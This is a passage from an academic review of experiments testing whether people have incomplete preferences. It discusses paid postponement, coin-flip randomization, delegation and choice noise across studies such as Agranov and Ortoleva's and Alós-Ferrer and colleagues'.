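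The size of the bonus also matters. Suppose the lottery pays $20 or nothing, and Beth has two attitudes to risk. The lottery is worth $7 to her on the cautious attitude and $9 on the bold one. She commits only when committing is at least as good as waiting on both attitudes, and otherwise postpones. With a bonus of 25 cents, she commits to the lottery if the sure sum is $7.25 or less, because the lottery and bonus together are worth at least that much on both attitudes. She commits to the sure sum if it is $8.75 or more. In between, she postpones. Each extra cent of bonus takes a cent off each end of this range, so with a bonus of $1 she would never postpone and her choices would not reveal her indecision.

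Beth's rule for postponing goes beyond the multi-utility model. Suppose the sure sum is $8. On her bold attitude, she would rather commit to the lottery, since $9.25 is more than the $9 she could have by waiting. On her cautious attitude, she would rather wait, since $8 is more than $7.25. The two attitudes conflict about waiting, as they do about the lottery, so unanimity allows her to postpone but does not require it.

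An experimenter who wants to infer indecision from postponement therefore needs another assumption. In *Are preferences incomplete?*, an earlier report on the project, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2004) adopt one that Danan had proposed. They assume that a person is undecided between two options if and only if she strictly prefers postponing the choice to committing to either one.

*Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* examines Beth's rule of leaving options open whenever she is in doubt. Under standard assumptions about choices between menus, even slight indecision makes a person who follows this rule value flexibility. A general liking for flexibility is therefore a poor guide to how undecided someone is, and the range of sums over which she will pay for it is a better one.

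### Do people pay because their tastes may change?

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that Danan and Ziegelmeyer's conclusion depends on an assumed link between incomplete preferences and a taste for flexibility. Economists already had another explanation for that taste, that people don't know what they will want later.

Suppose Ann expects to be either cautious or bold next week, with equal chances. If she postpones choosing between a lottery and a sure $8, she will take the $8 if she is cautious and the lottery, then worth $9 to her, if she is bold. Waiting is therefore worth $8.50 on average, while committing to either option now is worth $8. She will turn down any bonus below 50 cents for committing now, even though she has a complete ranking of the options every day.

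A single small bonus can't distinguish Ann from Beth, but several bonuses of different sizes could. The table gives the sure sums for which each of them would postpone:

| Bonus for committing | Ann (tastes may change) | Beth (undecided) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 cents | $7.20 to $8.80 | $7.10 to $8.90 |
| 25 cents | $7.50 to $8.50 | $7.25 to $8.75 |
| 50 cents | never | $7.50 to $8.50 |
| $1 | never | never |

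Ann's range shrinks twice as fast. At the lower end, her alternative to waiting is the lottery, so a higher sure sum makes waiting more attractive only if she turns out to be cautious and takes the sum. She thinks the chance of that is one half, so the sum must rise by two cents to offset each cent of bonus. At the upper end, the same reasoning applies to her chance of being bold.

Different odds would not help her match Beth. As long as she values a dollar equally in every mood, each extra cent of bonus narrows her range by at least four cents in total, while Beth's narrows by two. An experimenter could therefore vary the bonus and measure how fast the range shrinks, but this would identify undecided people only if they follow a rule close to Beth's.

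There is good evidence that many people behave like Ann when the choice concerns work. For *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Dean and McNeill (2014) hired people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to add pairs of three-digit numbers. Subjects compared flexible contracts, which had a low and a high target, with contracts that had only one of the targets. One flexible contract paid 20 cents for 20 correct answers and 40 cents for 50.

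In the baseline version, 35 percent of subjects would pay to have the flexible contract rather than either of the others, and 48 percent would do so for at least some targets and payments. These figures exclude the nearly half of subjects who failed a test for careless choices. Careless choices can look like a preference for flexibility, and including these subjects raises the 35 percent figure to 43 percent.

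Dean and McNeill think subjects were unsure how they would feel about effort and money when they had to work. If so, people who pay for a target should sometimes use it, and people who use a target should have been willing to pay for it. Both predictions largely held. Excluding indifferent subjects, 96 percent of those who used the low target had strictly preferred the flexible contract to one with only the high target. Among those who used the high target, 83 percent had strictly preferred the flexible contract to one with only the low target.

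Doubt about finishing in time seems unlikely to explain why subjects wanted flexibility, since few came close to the 15-minute limit, and those who did were somewhat less likely to want it. In a further experiment, the high target required a random number of answers, which subjects learned only after choosing a contract. More subjects wanted the flexible contract in this experiment, so uncertainty does seem to create a demand for flexibility.

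The percentages don't apply to Danan and Ziegelmeyer's subjects, because a person's attitude to a small lottery probably varies less from week to week than her willingness to do arithmetic. The match between what people paid for and what they later used doesn't rule out indecision. If Beth paid to keep two options and then tossed a coin each time, she would also end up using both. Later choices can more easily provide evidence against changing tastes than for them. If a person repeatedly paid to keep the sure sum available and then took the lottery every time, it would be hard to explain her payments by saying she expected her tastes to change. Danan and Ziegelmeyer drew only one decision per subject for the second session, too few to check this for individuals.

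A simpler precaution is to shorten the wait, so that subjects' tastes have little time to change. Dohmen and Gerasimou avoided a week's delay, and their subjects still deferred, but in only about 2 percent of decisions. In the headset experiments, which also took place in one sitting, people who could defer did so on about one menu in six. Changing tastes are therefore unlikely to explain all paid deferral, but neither experiment was also run with a week's wait, so it is hard to say how much the shorter wait reduced deferral.

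### Information, effort and regret

People may also pay to wait because they expect to learn something. Danan and Ziegelmeyer told subjects the sum, the prizes and the odds, so a subject had nothing more to learn about the options. But in a week she could get an unexpected bill that made the sure money more valuable, or ask a friend for advice. An experimenter can rule this out by stating every relevant fact in advance and having subjects make the postponed choice in the same session. Costa-Gomes and colleagues did roughly this in their second headset experiment, but they acknowledge that deferral alone still can't identify incomplete preferences.

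A subject whose preferences are tentatively incomplete, in Sen's sense, may hope to work out what she wants by thinking about it for a week. This kind of learning is compatible with incomplete preferences as an explanation for paying to postpone. If her preferences are assertively incomplete, she has little reason to pay for the week unless she follows a rule like Beth's, so an experiment with postponement may miss the people whose indecision is most lasting.

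A more serious rival explanation is that subjects defer to avoid effort. Dohmen and Gerasimou suggest that some may do so because finding their favourite lottery takes too much thought. The prices in these experiments do little to discourage this. If each of a subject's 75 decisions was equally likely to be drawn, the 50 pence charge in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment had an expected cost of about two thirds of a penny. Anyone who expected to save the 20 seconds or so that a first decision took, and who valued her time at more than about £1.20 an hour, should have deferred.

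Most subjects rarely deferred. Either they didn't mind the effort of choosing, or they focused on the 50 pence and ignored how unlikely they were to lose it. Either way, saving effort doesn't seem to have been a strong motive for most of them, though it could still explain why a few deferred often.

Danan and Ziegelmeyer reduced the effort of choosing by using simple options, but subjects could still avoid most of the thinking by postponing, because only one decision came back a week later. If every postponed decision came back, postponing would delay the effort without removing it. An experimenter could also charge for every postponement, whether or not the computer draws that decision.

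Regret seems a less promising explanation. A subject may fear that she will take the lottery, win nothing and wish she had taken the sure sum. But she faces the same risk if she chooses next week. Regret gives her a reason to postpone only if she would feel worse about an early choice, perhaps because she would spend the week having second thoughts. The experimenter could prevent this by having her choose and collect her prize on the same day. The experimenter could also compare people who learn the lottery's result even if they take the sure sum with people who learn it only if they take the lottery. If fear of regret makes people postpone, the two groups should postpone at different rates.

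Some people may pay to postpone a choice just because they like having options. An experimenter could check for this by offering a lottery and a slightly worse version of it. An undecided person can rank those two and should commit to the better one, whereas someone who values options for their own sake might pay to keep both. This check seems worthwhile because some subjects in the headset experiments deferred even when the menu had only one headset.

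People may also think that an important decision ought to take time. In seven experiments, Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, in *Decision importance as a cue for deferral*, found that people put off important decisions more than unimportant ones, whatever the options. They did so even in an experiment where deferring cost money and brought no material benefit. However, importance made no difference when one option was clearly dominant.

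This exception makes experiments on indecision harder to interpret. Someone who follows the habit will postpone when the lottery and the sum are both reasonable choices and commit when one is obviously better, so her range will look much like Beth's. Experimenters could estimate how much of the range comes from the importance of the choice by varying the stakes while keeping the trade-off between the options as similar as possible.

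Another approach is to remove the delay. Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, registered an experiment with 117 planned observations. Subjects compare lotteries over prizes of $30, $10 and $2 in a list where the chance of the top prize rises from row to row, and they can defer on any row. If the computer selects a deferred row for payment, the subject must choose a mixture that gives each lottery some chance. Because nobody has to wait, expected changes of taste and new information should play little part in the decision to defer.

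But deferring in this experiment means accepting a mixture, and someone with complete, convex preferences may want a mixture. A subject who prefers one lottery may also give up very little by deferring, because they could assign that lottery a 99 percent chance if the rules allow it. The registration, last updated in October 2022, still lists the trial as ongoing and gives no results.

Undecided people may also differ in whether they want to keep the choice. In *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences*, Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde designed an experiment to test whether the same person can value flexibility in one situation and dislike having to choose in another. Their main hypothesis is that a person's attitude depends on whether she can compare the options and on when any difficulty in comparing them will be resolved.

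## Will people pay to hand a hard choice to a coin or to another person?

Someone who postpones a choice between two job offers still has to make it later. She could avoid making it herself by tossing a coin or asking a friend to pick. Her willingness to pay for either is an imperfect sign of indecision, because people with complete preferences may also pay for a coin, and some undecided people may refuse to.

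A fair coin between jobs A and B averages 8 on her first evaluation and 7 on her second. Suppose using it costs half a point on each. Whether she pays depends on what her preferences are like:

| Her preferences | What the coin is worth before the fee | Does she pay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranks jobs by the plain average, so A and B tie | 7.5, the same as either job | no |
| Ann, whose tastes change | less than the job she prefers at that moment | no |
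| Cautious, goes by the lower evaluation | 7, compared with 6 for job B | yes, up to one point |
| Beth, who needs both evaluations to agree | she can't rank it against either job | her preferences leave it open |

Beth prefers each job to the coin only if the fee is above two points, because only then does each job beat the coin on both evaluations. We can therefore use a small fee to distinguish the cautious person from Ann and from someone facing a tie, but not to predict what Beth will do.

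The cautious person might pay for a coin toss that she can't overrule, even though she could toss her own coin for free. If her own coin picked job A, worth 5 to her, she would want to overrule it because she could still take job B, worth 6.

### The same question three times in a row

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to choose between two lotteries at a time, with prizes in tokens worth 5 cents each. In one "hard" pair, the first lottery had a 75% chance of paying 38 tokens and otherwise paid 77, while the second paid 16 or 94 with equal chances. In "easy" pairs, one lottery looked clearly better. In a third group, one lottery paid at least as much as the other whatever the die roll.

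In one part of the experiment, subjects answered each of ten questions four times, spaced well apart and without warning that they would repeat. In a later part, they answered seven of the questions three times in a row and knew about the repetition in advance. Only one randomly drawn round counted for payment.

When the repeats were far apart, 90 percent of subjects changed their answer to at least one question, and 71 percent did when the repeats were in a row. They switched almost only on hard pairs. When a hard pair was repeated in a row, they took a median of 7 seconds to answer the first time and 2 seconds each of the next two times, about as long as they needed to click on an obviously better lottery, so they don't seem to have thought the question through again. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the switching was deliberate, but they acknowledge that their data can't rule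 out tastes that fluctuate from one second to the next.

They found similar behaviour in three shorter experiments, where subjects answered a single question three times in a row:

- Half of 26 students switched between two lotteries with ten times the original stakes.
- About a third of 47 students switched between $12 now with $10 in two weeks, and $3 now with $22 in two weeks.
- Among 57 students, 42 percent switched between giving three people $13 each, and taking $17 while the other two got $27 and $1.

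The last question is closest to the choice between jobs, because it sets an equal split against a larger total.

In one of the four spaced repeats of each question, subjects could also pay one token to have the computer toss a fair coin between the two lotteries. Overall, 29 percent did so at least once, with 24 percent doing so on a hard pair, 8 percent on an easy pair and 4 percent on a pair where one lottery was plainly worse. The 4 percent who paid for a chance of getting the worse lottery are a rough measure of how many people were confused or careless.

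A subject paid 5 cents for the token only if the computer drew that round from the 61 in the two parts, so the expected cost was less than a tenth of a cent. This is evidence that a minority will pay a nominal fee, but it doesn't measure how much they value the coin. It may also understate how many people wanted to randomize, because they could have picked at random in their heads for free.

### What people said they were doing

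At the end of their experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva asked subjects why they had given different answers when the same question was repeated in a row. Two assistants independently sorted the replies and agreed on how to classify 52 of the people who had switched. Of these, 41 said they had switched on purpose, 6 said they had changed their minds, 1 said they were indifferent, and none reported a mistake.

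About 70 percent of those who switched on purpose mentioned hedging, diversifying or combining safer and riskier lotteries. Between 40 and 48 percent, depending on the assistant, mentioned improving their earnings, and 10 to 12 percent wanted to hand over the decision. Fewer than 7 percent mentioned that the choice was difficult. Most of them therefore seemed to switch to spread their risk rather than because they couldn't decide.

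But only one round counted, so subjects could not spread their risk by varying their answers. Varying them gave a subject some chance of playing each lottery, but for any given sum, at least one of the two lotteries offers as good a chance of winning it as the mixture does. Someone with cautious preferences may still like the mixture, because it is not too bad on any of her utility functions. Others may have applied a rule that would make sense if all three rounds paid out. The replies are good evidence that people switched on purpose, but weaker evidence that switching satisfied their preferences.

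### Following the mouse

Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated the experiment with 49 students at the University of Southern California and recorded their mouse movements. Each movement began at the bottom centre of the screen, and the two lotteries were in the top corners. A path that bends away from the straight line to the chosen lottery suggests that the subject felt some pull towards the other one.

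Eighty-four percent of subjects switched when repeats were far apart, and 65 percent did when they were in a row. In the spaced repeats, the paths bent as much on later answers as on the first. When the repeats were in a row, the paths bent most on the first answer and were much straighter afterwards. Adamo and Coricelli infer that subjects planned all three answers when they first saw the question.

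The straighter mouse paths suggest that people weren't deliberating afresh each time, but someone who had stopped paying attention might also move the mouse directly. With the repeats in a row, paths also bent more when subjects switched than when they kept their first choice. If they were carrying out a finished plan, we might expect both kinds of movement to be equally direct.

The replication also found more signs of error. Twelve of the 49 subjects switched on pairs where one lottery was plainly better, which almost nobody had done in the original study. On the seven questions used in both parts, these twelve switched an average of 3.6 times when the repeats were far apart and 1.1 times when they were in a row. The other 37 switched about 2.3 times in each part. Error probably explains much of the switching by the twelve, while switching by the other 37 is easier to see as deliberate.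 But on hard questions, switching in one part did not predict switching in the other, although it had in Agranov and Ortoleva's study.

The contrast between hard and easy questions is also less secure. In the replication by Manghi and colleagues, 109 students in Rome answered questions about a new set of lotteries. When the repeated questions came in a row, 27 percent of repeated answers to hard questions differed from the first answer, compared with 20 percent for easy questions, where one lottery looks better to most people. If people vary their answers nearly as often on easy questions, a conflict they can't resolve is unlikely to be the only reason.

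### Naming a price for a mixture

A fair coin may give the wrong odds. The cautious person's best mixture, for example, gives job A a 3/8 chance. In *Paying for randomization and indecisiveness*, Ong and Qiu (2023) let people set their own odds and then asked how much they would pay to use them.

The study used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide €20 and the other, the receiver, accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, both get nothing. A receiver who is offered €5 may want the money but also resent the unequal split. She knows what will happen either way, so any difficulty in choosing can't come from uncertainty about the facts.

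Each of the 96 receivers first accepted or rejected every possible offer from €0 to €10, then set a probability of accepting each one, in steps of 10 percentage points. Finally, the computer drew one of the unequal offers, and the receiver stated whether she would pay various fees, up to €2, to have it accepted with the probability she had set instead of using her original answer.

A person with ordinary expected utility would mix at most once, at an offer she found exactly as good as rejecting. But 86.5 percent of receivers mixed on at least two offers, and on average they mixed on about 5 of the 11. They also gave better offers a higher chance. The median probability of accepting was 30 percent for an offer of €4 and 70 percent for €6. The table shows what they would pay for the offer that the computer drew:

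| Chance of accepting | Receivers | Would pay something | Median fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 100 percent | 49 | 4 | would not use the mixture even for free |
| 10 to 30 percent | 19 | 13 | €0.20 |
| 40 to 60 percent | 10 | 9 | €0.80 |
| 70 to 90 percent | 18 | 9 | €0.10 |

About two thirds of those who mixed (31 of 47) would pay, and people whose odds were close to even would pay the most. These sums are much larger than the price of Agranov and Ortoleva's coin, and exact ties can't explain them.

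Some of the 31 receivers who would pay may have changed their minds about the offer. Of the 31, 22 had originally rejected it. Rejecting earned them nothing, while a 50 percent chance of accepting €5 was worth €2.50 on average. The experiment didn't let receivers change their answers, so one who now wished she had accepted would pay for the mixture to get a chance at the money. The 9 who had originally accepted are stronger evidence of indecision, since mixing lowered their expected earnings even before the fee. But there were only 9 of them, and some may have come to prefer rejecting.

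A mixture can also serve as a partial punishment. A receiver may be sure that an offer of €5 deserves some penalty, but not the loss of the whole €20. Rejecting it half the time halves what the proposer can expect to get. She would pay for the mixture because it is her favourite option, not because she can't decide.

### An urn with unknown contents

Cettolin and Riedl let subjects randomize for free between two bets that they might be unable to rank because they didn't know the odds of one of them. One urn held 100 red and black balls in known proportions, which changed by 5 balls from one question to the next over 21 questions. The other urn also held 100 red and black balls, but only a colleague of the experimenters knew the proportions. Subjects chose a winning colour and then, in each question, the urn to draw from. A ball of the winning colour paid €15. Subjects could also say that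 they were indifferent, and a fair chance device then picked the urn.

Someone who puts a single number on her chance of winning with the unknown urn can be indifferent between the urns in only one question. If she instead follows Bewley's model and puts her chance between 40 and 60 percent, she can't rank the urns when the known chance is 45, 50 or 55 percent. About half of the subjects chose the middle answer more than once, but hardly any did when a sure payment replaced the unknown urn. Carelessness or a failure to notice small differences should have produced repeated middle answers in both cases.

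A cautious rule doesn't explain these answers either, for the same reason it couldn't explain the ranges in the experiment with shapes. Complete preferences can explain repeated mixing only if we drop an assumption called Certainty Independence, which implies that mixing an uncertain bet with a known lottery provides no hedge.

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, designed a second experiment to separate people with incomplete preferences from people who have complete preferences and like randomizing. Among people with the puzzling pattern, about half behaved consistently with incomplete preferences, about a third behaved as though they liked randomizing, and the rest fitted both explanations. About half of all participants had shown the pattern in the first experiment, which suggests that roughly a quarter of all participants were undecided and a sixth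 liked to randomize. Further experiments gave evidence against mistakes, regret and distorted perceptions of probability as explanations.

### What does a fee reveal?

Cettolin and Riedl treat a preference for randomizing as an alternative to incomplete preferences, whereas Ong and Qiu treat it as a sign of them. If a receiver would pay 80 cents for an even chance of accepting or rejecting, Ong and Qiu would call her undecided, but Cettolin and Riedl would classify her as someone who likes randomizing.

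Paying to randomize can be read as evidence of a taste for randomizing, because someone who strictly prefers a mixture should accept a small enough fee, while someone who merely can't rank the options has no such reason to pay. On this reading, a person who mixes repeatedly when it is free but never when there is a fee has incomplete preferences. This inference assumes that undecided people spend money only on things they strictly prefer, which is like Bewley's inertia with the free options as the status quo. Without that assumption, Beth may pay half a point for the coin, since she can't rank the coin with the fee against either job.

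Ong and Qiu need a different assumption, that an undecided person completes her preferences cautiously. They describe a receiver with two "selves", one that wants money and one that wants fairness. If she judges each option by the lower of the values the two selves give it, like the cautious person with the job offers, she should pay for a mixture. If she instead picked on impulse, she would be just as undecided but would have no reason to pay.

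Ong and Qiu accept that, even if the cautious rule is right, the preferences an undecided person reveals by choosing are complete, and only her underlying preferences are incomplete. The fee she pays can't show that they are incomplete, because someone with complete preferences who ranked mixtures the same way would pay the same amount. A willingness to pay is good evidence against a tie, and against tastes that change between answers but are definite at each one. Whether it counts for or against incomplete preferences depends on which assumption about undecided people is right, and these experiments don't test that.

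Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, instead charged subjects 0.10 yuan to choose between a bet and a sure payment, but let them have the computer pick at random for free. Most subjects let the computer pick. The researchers argue that when choosing and randomizing are both free, as in Cettolin and Riedl's first experiment, people may toss a coin in their heads and then report a definite choice.

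The charge for choosing also gives people with complete preferences a reason to let the computer pick at random. If a bet is worth 10 yuan to someone and the sure payment is 10.10, a random pick costs her 0.05 yuan on average, which is less than the charge. She does better to let the computer pick whenever the two options are within 0.20 yuan of each other. She would therefore do so over a range of sure payments up to 0.40 yuan wide without being indecisive, and only wider ranges need another explanation.

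In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) tested whether people still want a mixture after they have made it. In the first part, 900 online participants could mix two lotteries in any proportion. In the second, they could mix one of the original lotteries with the mixture they had made. Someone who made the mixture because it was her favourite option should now put all the weight on it. If her proportions reflected a noisy preference for one of the lotteries, she should keep leaning towards that lottery.

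About half of the mixtures people specified put some weight on both lotteries. Of these, 75 to 80 percent fitted noisy preferences, and fewer than 15 percent of observations fitted convex preferences. Many people who ask for a mixture therefore seem not to prefer it to both of its parts, which is hard to reconcile with the view in *Ranges of Randomization* that preferences for randomization are "prevalent and widespread".

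Adeney's evidence on indecision is less direct. Participants could skip a question and receive an unseen substitute lottery, and they skipped 10 to 15 percent of the questions in the first part. But an undecided person might not want an unknown lottery. If she picked her proportions arbitrarily instead, she would fit the pattern for noisy preferences about half the time by chance. The share of skipped questions could therefore understate indecision, though some people may have skipped questions just to save effort.

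### University applicants and the wish to avoid responsibility

A person who knows which option she prefers may still want a coin to choose, so that she isn't responsible for the result. Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker studied this idea in *Flipping a Coin* (2018), using laboratory experiments and data from a German clearinghouse for university admissions. In an early version, as summarized by Agranov and Ortoleva, between 15 and 53 percent of laboratory subjects let a lottery pick among the available allocations instead of choosing one themselves. Dwenger and her colleagues attributed this to an aversion to responsibility.

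Applicants to the clearinghouse had to submit several rankings of universities at the same time, although only one would count. A significant fraction ranked the universities inconsistently, even when they had no strategic reason to. An applicant who puts Munich above Berlin on one list and below it on another lets the choice between them depend on which list counts.

These decisions were important, so the evidence usefully complements laboratory studies of small lotteries. But the applicants didn't pay a fee to randomize. Ranking inconsistently made those with a definite favourite more likely to miss it, but those who were undecided gave up nothing they clearly preferred. Some applicants may also have misunderstood the forms or given one list less attention than another. The inconsistent rankings fit indecision, avoidance of responsibility and error about equally well.

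As with postponement, a choice with an obvious answer, such as job A or the better-paid A+, could help separate the explanations. Someone who dislikes being responsible for any outcome might want a coin even there. Experimenters could also vary whether other people find out who made the decision. Fear of blame should make people pay more for a coin when others will find out, while a conflict between two evaluations should matter just as much in private.

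### Asking another person

A friend can do more than a coin for the person with the job offers. The friend may know more about the two employers, save her the effort of comparing them, or share the blame if the job turns out badly. Steffel and Williams (2018) propose in *Delegating Decisions* that people recruit others to make choices they might regret. Someone with a complete ranking can have all of these reasons to delegate, so paying a friend to choose is weaker evidence of indecision than paying for a coin flip.

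She may instead be unable to rank the jobs but still refuse to let anyone else choose, because she cares about making her own decisions. An experimenter who counted only people willing to delegate would miss her.

The fees in the experiments above were for chance devices, so they don't measure what people would pay another person to choose. An experiment could measure this by offering the same subject three services at separate prices: a coin toss, a stranger who must toss the same coin and announce the result as his own decision, and a stranger who can study the options and choose freely. The first two give her the same chance of each job. If she would pay more for the stranger with the coin, that would suggest she wants someone else to take responsibility, because his advice is no better than the coin's. Any further amount she would pay for the stranger who chooses freely would reflect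 how much she values his judgment. Only the amount she would pay for the coin toss could be a sign of indecision, and interpreting it that way would still require an assumption about how undecided people choose.

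## How much inconsistency does indecision explain?

Most people in these experiments may have a settled ranking of the options but make more mistakes when two options are close in value. People judging which of two lines is longer, or which of two pictures contains more dots, also make more mistakes as the difference shrinks. If the brain estimates the value of a job or a lottery with similar random error, people could reverse their choices without being undecided or wanting to randomize.

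Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) make a detailed case for this view in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*. They estimated a utility function for each of 103 students in Zurich from the student's choices between 20 pairs of lotteries. They then examined the students' choices between 37 other pairs, each shown four times at scattered points. Because the utilities were estimated from different choices, a student's reversals on a pair could not make its two lotteries look close in utility.

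All but three students changed an answer at least once. But students gave the same answer all four times in 81 percent of the 3,811 cases, counting each student facing each pair as one case. They changed their answers more often on pairs with similar utilities. Across the 37 pairs, the correlation between the average distance in utility and the average consistency of the answers was 0.71.

### Were the hard questions just close ones?

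Agranov and Ortoleva concluded that differences in utility do little to explain reversals, because the size of the difference added little to their predictions once they had labelled the questions as hard or easy. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that the labels already reflect how close the utilities are. The expected values of the two lotteries differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard pairs and by at least 15 in the easy ones. Agranov and Ortoleva also used a pretest to pick the hard questions, looking for ones that took people a long time and split them about evenly, and both are typical signs of close utilities.

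The Zurich experiment included seven of the original pairs and 30 new ones that fell between the hard and easy pairs. Students were inconsistent in 50 percent of cases on the hard pairs, 16 percent on the new pairs and 1.5 percent on the easy pairs, as we would expect if inconsistency rises gradually with closeness.

Labeling pairs as hard or dominated may capture something besides how close the options are in utility. On the seven original pairs, utility distance alone explained 8 percent of the variation in consistency, and adding the labels raised this to 25 percent. But the labels may have helped only because the estimated utilities are rough, since they rest on 20 choices and a simple formula. The reanalysis therefore shows that noise could have produced Agranov and Ortoleva's scattered reversals, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

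### Do people carry out the mixtures they ask for?

If people reverse their answers because they want a mixture, they should ask for the same mixture when they can have it directly. In the second part of the Zurich experiment, students filled an urn with four balls to set the chance of each lottery. The urn allowed the same mixtures that four repeated choices could produce. In the 945 cases where students asked for a mixture, their earlier choices had matched it only 15 percent of the time.

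Even students who randomize deliberately will often miss an exact match by chance. A student who wants a 50 percent mixture and tosses a mental coin before each answer will split her four answers evenly only 3/8 of the time. Still, if all the students had randomized this way, using the odds they later chose, about 40 percent of the cases should have matched. They should also have given the same answer all four times in about 25 percent of the cases, but they did so in 61 percent. Deliberate mixing therefore seems a poor explanation for most scattered reversals. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people randomize on purpose when a question is repeated several times in a row and the experimenter has told them it will be.

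The mismatch is much weaker evidence about indecision. An undecided person like Beth has no favourite mixture to carry out, so she might toss a coin each time she chooses and later fill the urn arbitrarily.

The same data limit how often the students could have been tossing fair coins. They split their four answers evenly in 204 cases. A fair coin produces an even split 3/8 of the time, so even if all of these splits came from coin tosses, students were tossing coins in at most about 544 cases, or 14 percent. Those cases would account for about 476 of the 716 in which a student was inconsistent. Indecision of this kind could therefore explain at most about two thirds of the inconsistency, and probably less, because noise in choices between nearly equal lotteries also produces even splits. This limit doesn't apply to undecided people who follow impulses that lean towards one option.

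In another experiment, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues offered 221 people online a coin toss at four prices:

| Price of the coin | Share of decisions in which people took it |
| --- | --- |
| Free | 11.9% |
| 10 pence | 5.9% |
| 30 pence | 3.8% |
| 50 pence | 3.8% |

When the coin cost something, people took it 4.5 percent of the time on average, and 165 of them never paid for it. Carelessness may explain many of the tosses, since people took a coin, free or paid, in 5.2 percent of decisions where one lottery was plainly better, compared with 7.0 percent on hard pairs. People who changed their answers more often were not noticeably more likely to take the coin.

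Only one of the 76 decisions counted for payment, so a coin that cost 10 pence had an expected cost of about an eighth of a penny. Even so, this price halved demand, so most people didn't much want whatever the coin offered them. As the previous section explained, this is stronger evidence against a taste for mixing than against indecision.

When asked, 90 percent of participants said they had noticed the repeated questions, and 84 percent of those said they had tried to be consistent. Of the 31 who had not tried, 12 described changing their minds and 10 described hedging. These answers fit well with noise as the cause of inconsistency, but undecided people might also have tried to repeat their earlier answers.

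### When people meet their own mixtures again

Adeney's experiment also seems to favour noise. People mixed two lotteries and later mixed one of them with the first mixture, and 76 to 78 percent of the mixtures fitted noisy preferences.

The test for noise compares two choices. Suppose someone first gives lottery X 70 percent of the weight and lottery Y the rest. She presumably prefers X to Y, so she should also prefer X to the resulting mixture and give X at least half of the weight when choosing between them. If she had first given X only 30 percent, she should now give it no more than half. If she had split the weight evenly, she would have shown no preference, so she would pass the test whatever she did next.

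This makes the test easy to pass. Adeney calculates that people who chose every weight at random would pass 60 percent of the time, or 68 percent if their first weights followed the pattern of people's actual choices, which included many even splits. In the version where people set each mixture with a slider, even splits accounted for about 31 points of the 76 percent pass rate, and an undecided person might well choose an even split. Among uneven mixtures, about 65 percent passed, compared with 55 percent expected by chance. People's weights therefore contain some information about their preferences, but much of the 76 percent would have occurred without it.

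The evidence against convex preferences also depends on the version of the experiment. In another slider version, Adeney told people that their earlier mixtures would reappear. With this notice, 24 percent of mixtures fitted convex preferences, compared with 15 percent without it and 18 percent expected by chance. Some people in the original version may not have recognized the mixture they had made. People also gave less weight to lotteries with more possible outcomes, and a mixture usually has more outcomes than either of its parts, so someone who liked the odds of her mixture could still have disliked it for looking complicated.

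Adeney treats skipping a question as a sign that a person doesn't know what she prefers. People who skipped a choice between two lotteries got an unseen substitute, which was a random mixture of those two lotteries.

This is a doubtful measure of incompleteness. If Beth can't rank two lotteries, she can't rank their mixtures either, so she has no reason to prefer the computer's mixture to one of her own. Adeney accepts that the skipping rate is probably a lower bound. He also excluded 24 people who had skipped every question in one of the two parts, who may have been among the most undecided. Saving effort was probably not a strong motive for skipping, because everyone had to wait 10 seconds before each new question.

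If people skipped a question because of a lasting gap in their preferences, they should have skipped again when one of the same lotteries reappeared beside a mixture of the two. They skipped the second question 24 percent of the time after skipping the first, compared with 6 percent after answering it. The difference could reflect gaps in their preferences for particular lotteries, or that some people skip more than others. How often people opt out also varies with the form of the opt-out, since Nielsen and Rigotti's participants said they didn't know in only 3 percent of their answers.

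### Asking people how precise their preferences are

Some researchers have asked people to report a range of values instead of giving them an opt-out. These studies often concern preference reversals, in which a person chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet she turned down.

Suppose one bet gives an 80 percent chance of $10 and another gives a 20 percent chance of $45. A person chooses the first bet. When asked for prices, she can say only that the first is worth between $6 and $8 and the second between $4 and $14. If she names the middle of each range, she prices the first at $7 and the second at $9, so she puts a higher price on the bet she didn't choose. The second range can extend higher because nobody would value the first bet above its $10 prize.

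Butler and Loomes (2007), in *Imprecision as an account of the preference reversal phenomenon*, measured imprecision in an experiment to see how many preference reversals it could explain. Their model predicts both the familiar reversal and an opposite one that researchers had apparently not reported before. Random mistakes would not obviously favour one direction in one task and the opposite direction in another, so this is some evidence that imprecision matters.

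In the experiment reported in *On preference imprecision* (Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer, 2015), imprecision varied sensibly with the structure of the lotteries and was related to how much people's choices varied, but it was not a main cause of the violations of standard theory studied. It also did not change systematically with experience, whereas Dohmen and Gerasimou found that people became much more consistent with practice. If stated imprecision stays about the same while inconsistency falls, imprecision can't be the only source of the inconsistency, though the two experiments used different tasks.

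*Ranges of Randomization*, by Agranov and Ortoleva, reports the ranges over which people chose to randomize between two options. One option stayed fixed while the other varied from question to question, and people could randomize in every question. In an earlier version of the paper, as Adeney summarizes it, over 75 percent of subjects randomized in at least two thirds of the questions. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that imprecise preferences could explain such ranges just as well as a taste for randomizing could.

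A range is difficult to interpret even when people report it sincerely. Bayrak and Hey's survey of this research found that researchers have used "imprecision" to mean vagueness, incompleteness, randomness, unsureness and "thick indifference curves", among other things. Someone with a settled value of $7 might report a range of $6 to $8 because she knows her answers vary, while Beth might report the same range because her two evaluations disagree. A correlation between wide ranges and frequent reversals would not show which of these reasons was typical.

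### Fitting an incomplete ranking to choices

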